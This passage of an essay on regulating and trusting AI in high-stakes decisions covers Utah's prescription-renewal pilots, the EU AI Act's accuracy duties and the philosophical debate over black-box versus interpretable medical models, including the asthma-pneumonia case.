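Staged deployment helps most if early results can stop later stages. In an earlier Utah pilot, a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the second stage can start only if the first is safe. Doctors also analyse each disagreement with the system and assess its risk.

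The state's contract with Nolla Health adds protections that do not depend on statistics. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm, and allows outside auditors to receive anonymised data to check the company's results. It includes a statement that the state does not endorse the technology. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the system counts as a medical device that needs federal review.

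### Legal duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act will set general standards for providers of high-risk systems rather than terms for each pilot. High-risk uses include some decisions about jobs, education and credit. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup plans. If a system keeps learning, providers must deal with the risk that it will learn from its own biased outputs.

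The article does not set a minimum accuracy or a maximum failure rate. The appropriate levels vary with the system's purpose, so a great deal will depend on technical standards and how regulators apply them. A provider could report a high score on a weak test, although the Act's separate duties on data, risk management and human oversight make this harder to justify.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts and toys. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives both dates.

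### A track record or an explanation

A hospital could have a proof, a safety case and a successful pilot without knowing how its network determines a dose. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the hospital could then be justified in trusting the network.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that insisting on explanations of how AI systems reach their decisions, at the expense of accuracy, could harm patients, and that regulators should instead demand careful validation for a specific use. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still do not fully understand how lithium treats bipolar disorder. Plausible explanations have also misled them. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were a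 known warning sign of sudden death. A large trial then found that two of these drugs more than doubled the death rate.

Durán and Formanek defend a more general version in *Grounds for Trust*, a 2018 paper on computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow step by step. They hold that a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can inspect the whole process. Evidence of reliability can come from checking the program against its mathematical model and against observations, testing whether results survive small changes, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

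Their account fits simulations better than deep networks. Scientists usually write a simulation from equations they already have reason to believe, so they can check whether the program solves those equations correctly. Nobody has an equation for the right diagnosis that they could check a network against, so judging its reliability depends more on its track record.

A track record also has to be for a particular type of process. Waymo's cars drove reliably on city streets but less reliably near freeway construction. Any one event belongs to many types of process, each with its own success rate, and philosophers call the problem of choosing the relevant type the generality problem. To choose, a hospital needs some idea of which differences between patients affect the network's answers, which requires at least a little insight into how the network works.

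Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues against using black-box models for serious decisions in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She objects to explaining a network afterwards with a simpler model, because one that matches the network 90% of the time explains it wrongly the other 10%. If the simpler model always matched, people could use it instead of the network. She also disputes that interpretable models are usually less accurate. Her best-known example is a model with three short rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, using only age, sex and the number of previous offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that can use more than 130 pieces of information.

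A medical case supports her concern about relying on results alone. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described models trained on hospital records that had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern was real, because doctors sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A network that used the pattern to send such patients home could have killed them. Testing on held-out records would not have revealed the danger, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care. The researchers noticed the problem because one of their models was simple enough to read.

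London could reply that testing a model's predictions of deaths in old records does not validate using it to decide whom to send home. A trial of those decisions would have exposed the mistake, as the trial of heart drugs did, but it would have endangered patients. Reading the model exposed the mistake without that risk. His comparison with drugs also assumes that the product stays the same after the trial, as aspirin does, but a developer can replace a network overnight.

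Interpretability has limits too. Rudin's examples work best when a task has a few meaningful inputs, and tasks with images or free text rarely do. For images, she recommends classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. The classifier that explained a bird by presenting cars was one of these, and Biecek and Samek take its failure as evidence that interpretability does not make a model robust. A person can also understand a rule and still not see that it is wrong, as happened to doctors with the heart drugs.

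For dosing, the hospital could follow Rudin's advice and first try a formula based on weight, age and kidney function. If a deep network were clearly better, London's argument would favour using it after a proper trial. The hospital could still look for partial explanations, for example by checking whether the network internally uses weight to calculate the dose. Confirming this would give doctors some reason to expect sensible doses for patients heavier than any in the trial, whom the track record does not cover, though it would not explain every recommendation.
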